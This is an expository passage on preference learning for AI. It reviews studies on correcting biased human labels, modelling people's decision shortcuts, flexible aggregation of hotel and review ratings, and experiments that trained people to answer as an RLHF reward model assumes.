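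Horter and colleagues report that their method made language models choose biased responses less often, even though most of the labels in the training data were biased. Collecting more of these labels would not have reduced the bias. But the method needs a fairly good detector. Suppose 75 people choose the biased response and 25 the correct one. If the detector gives the biased choices a D of 0.9 and the correct ones 0.1, the correct response gets the higher score. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the biased response still scores higher, with a total β of 20 against 18 for the correct one (own calculations).

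The labels were simulated, and the questions, such as which of two statements is more probable, had known answers. A language model may detect an error of probability without any information about the person. Without information about Ben, though, it can't distinguish miscounting from really caring more about the eight postboxes. If it marks down his answers because most people care more about stop signs, it replaces his values with its own estimate of what people value. The model would also be of little use if someone underweights large numbers in every long query, because there would be no reliable answers to long queries to learn from.

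### Learning the shortcut

The learner can try to work out how a person reached their biased answers instead of discounting them. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, model a choice between two kidney patients as two steps. The person first simplifies each feature, for instance by noting only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. They then combine the simplified features, perhaps by counting how many favour each patient, or by following the one feature that matters most to them. The learner uses each person's choices to estimate how they carry out both steps.

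Cousins and colleagues report that these models predicted people's real choices about kidneys at least as accurately as earlier models did. The new models are also easier to check, because a person can read the learned rule and say whether it describes how they think.

For higher-order comparisons, a learner's candidate rules could include counting, averaging and underweighting large numbers. The learner would soon infer that Ben counts mistakes, but his answers would provide little information about his utility gaps because he never uses them. The learner would also have to decide whether to copy the rule or correct for it. A person who ignores the number of dependents may be taking a shortcut, or may believe that the number shouldn't matter.

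Even a model that predicts every answer can lead to the wrong decision rule, because a person who underweights large numbers can give Comptron the same answers as someone who adds correctly but has different gaps. Cousins and colleagues also assume that the order of the two options doesn't affect the answer, which excludes the order effect that Broukhim and colleagues found in ratings of chatbot responses.

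### Assuming less about the person

If we don't know which shortcut people use, we can choose a response model that fits many of them. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) study how people combine ratings of several criteria into an overall rating, for example how a hotel's cleanliness and location affect its score. They assume only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score, whereas most researchers assume a weighted sum.

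Suppose a guest judges a hotel by its worst aspect. A hotel with ratings of 5 and 1 then scores 1, while one with two ratings of 3 scores 3. A weighted sum with equal weights gives both hotels the same score, and any other weights get the comparison wrong for some pair of hotels. Kitch and Shah prove that for some preferences that meet their assumption, the best weighted sum is little better than guessing.

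Very flexible models usually need more data, so their method penalises departures from a weighted sum. It tries several penalty sizes and keeps the one that best predicts ratings it has set aside. They prove that the error disappears with enough data for any preferences that meet the assumption, and that the method does nearly as well as an ordinary weighted sum when a weighted sum is correct.

On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, the part of the error that a better model could remove was up to 69% lower with the method than with a weighted sum. The improvement was modest compared with the noise in the ratings, which no model can remove. Kitch and Shah also applied the method to reviews for a machine learning conference. They estimated that almost 16% of paper decisions would change if all reviewers combined their criteria in the way typical of the group, although this figure relies on a simplified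 model of how the conference makes decisions.

These results come from real people, but from ratings rather than comparisons. More importantly, a flexible estimator is designed to learn how people combine things, even when they do it badly. If it learned from someone who counts n copies as √n, it would reproduce the square root. It would also fail for someone who judges a list by the average of its mistakes. An extra mistake can make the list seem better to that person, which violates the method's only assumption.

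### Training people to answer as the model assumes

The learner can also keep its response model and change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports experiments in which people compared short clips of a van on a grid. The van lost a point for each move, gained points for coins and for reaching its goal, and lost points if it ran into a sheep. Participants learned the points in advance, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer under any response model. They tried to make people judge clips either by summed reward, the total people are asked about in a higher-order comparison, or by regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour.

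In one experiment, participants saw the total for each clip on the screen. In another, participants practised calculating it. They then compared 18 pairs of clips, 12 of them with feedback, and learned which considerations to ignore, such as whether the van seemed likely to score well later. Some of the trained participants moved on to an unfamiliar game with different points. A further experiment changed only the question, which was originally "Which path do you prefer?" For summed reward, it became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" For regret, it became a question about better decision-making.

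The table shows how many answers matched the intended response model, first in a control group and then after the change.

| Change | People per group | Match with summed reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | 39 to 43 | 48.6% to 75.3% | 55.9% to 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% to 75.5% | 68.8% to 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% to 86.3% | 72.9% to 72.6% |
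| New question | 9 | 54.8% to 65.2% | 69.9% to 68.7% |

Without help, people's answers matched regret more often than summed reward in all four experiments. This would be a systematic error for a learner that assumes people add up rewards, and all four changes reduced it. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from less noise, because they count all mismatches alike.

Training was less successful for regret, which is harder to calculate. People who had to apply it in the new game found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned to add up rewards, and rated their own ability to do the calculation lower. Training may have the same problem with long comparisons, where the calculation is also demanding. Rewording the question is much easier than training people, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game that included chance, a question meant to focus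 people on the expected result of a path moved their answers significantly towards regret.

People may also follow a rule they don't believe in. Participants rated whether they agreed that the better path was the one with the higher figure, on a seven-point scale where 7 meant they always agreed. Those trained on summed reward averaged 4.2, and those trained on regret averaged 6.3. The researchers also asked the trained groups directly which path had the higher figure, so the answers partly measured arithmetic. Following such a rule does no harm in the game, because the researchers had set the points themselves. With real values, training could replace a person's concern for fairness, or for where the robot is heading, with a sum that is convenient for the learner.

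Better answers didn't always lead to a better learned reward. After people were trained on summed reward in the same game, their answers fitted the model well, but the learner often failed to find a reward that made the van drive well. Most of the clips were equally long, so adding a point to every step would have raised both totals by the same amount. The learner therefore couldn't determine from those comparisons whether a step should add or subtract points. If steps add points, the van can keep raising its total by moving instead of finishing. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the goal early.

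### Doing the addition for people

Showing totals had one of the largest effects in these experiments, although participants weren't told to use them. This fits the earlier evidence that people in the laboratory stopped choosing a worse combination of gambles once they saw its combined payoffs. Confusion matrices help in a similar way because they present counts that are already tallied. But showing total utilities requires the utility gaps, which the learner is meant to estimate.

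The screen could start with provisional gaps based on the person's own answers to short queries. For the ten-image query, it might show that, judging by the person's earlier choices, the stop signs count for 1.8 and the postboxes for 1.6. The person would then check a sum instead of working it out, and could object if the result seemed wrong. This should help someone who adds badly but judges single mistakes well. It would not help if the short answers were biased, because the totals would repeat that bias while appearing precise.

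People might also accept whatever total they see, just as Wu's participants rarely objected to switched answers. A researcher could measure this by showing some participants totals that deliberately use the wrong gaps, for instance with the weight of a stop sign halved, and counting how many notice. If few do, the learner should collect people's own answers before showing them any totals.
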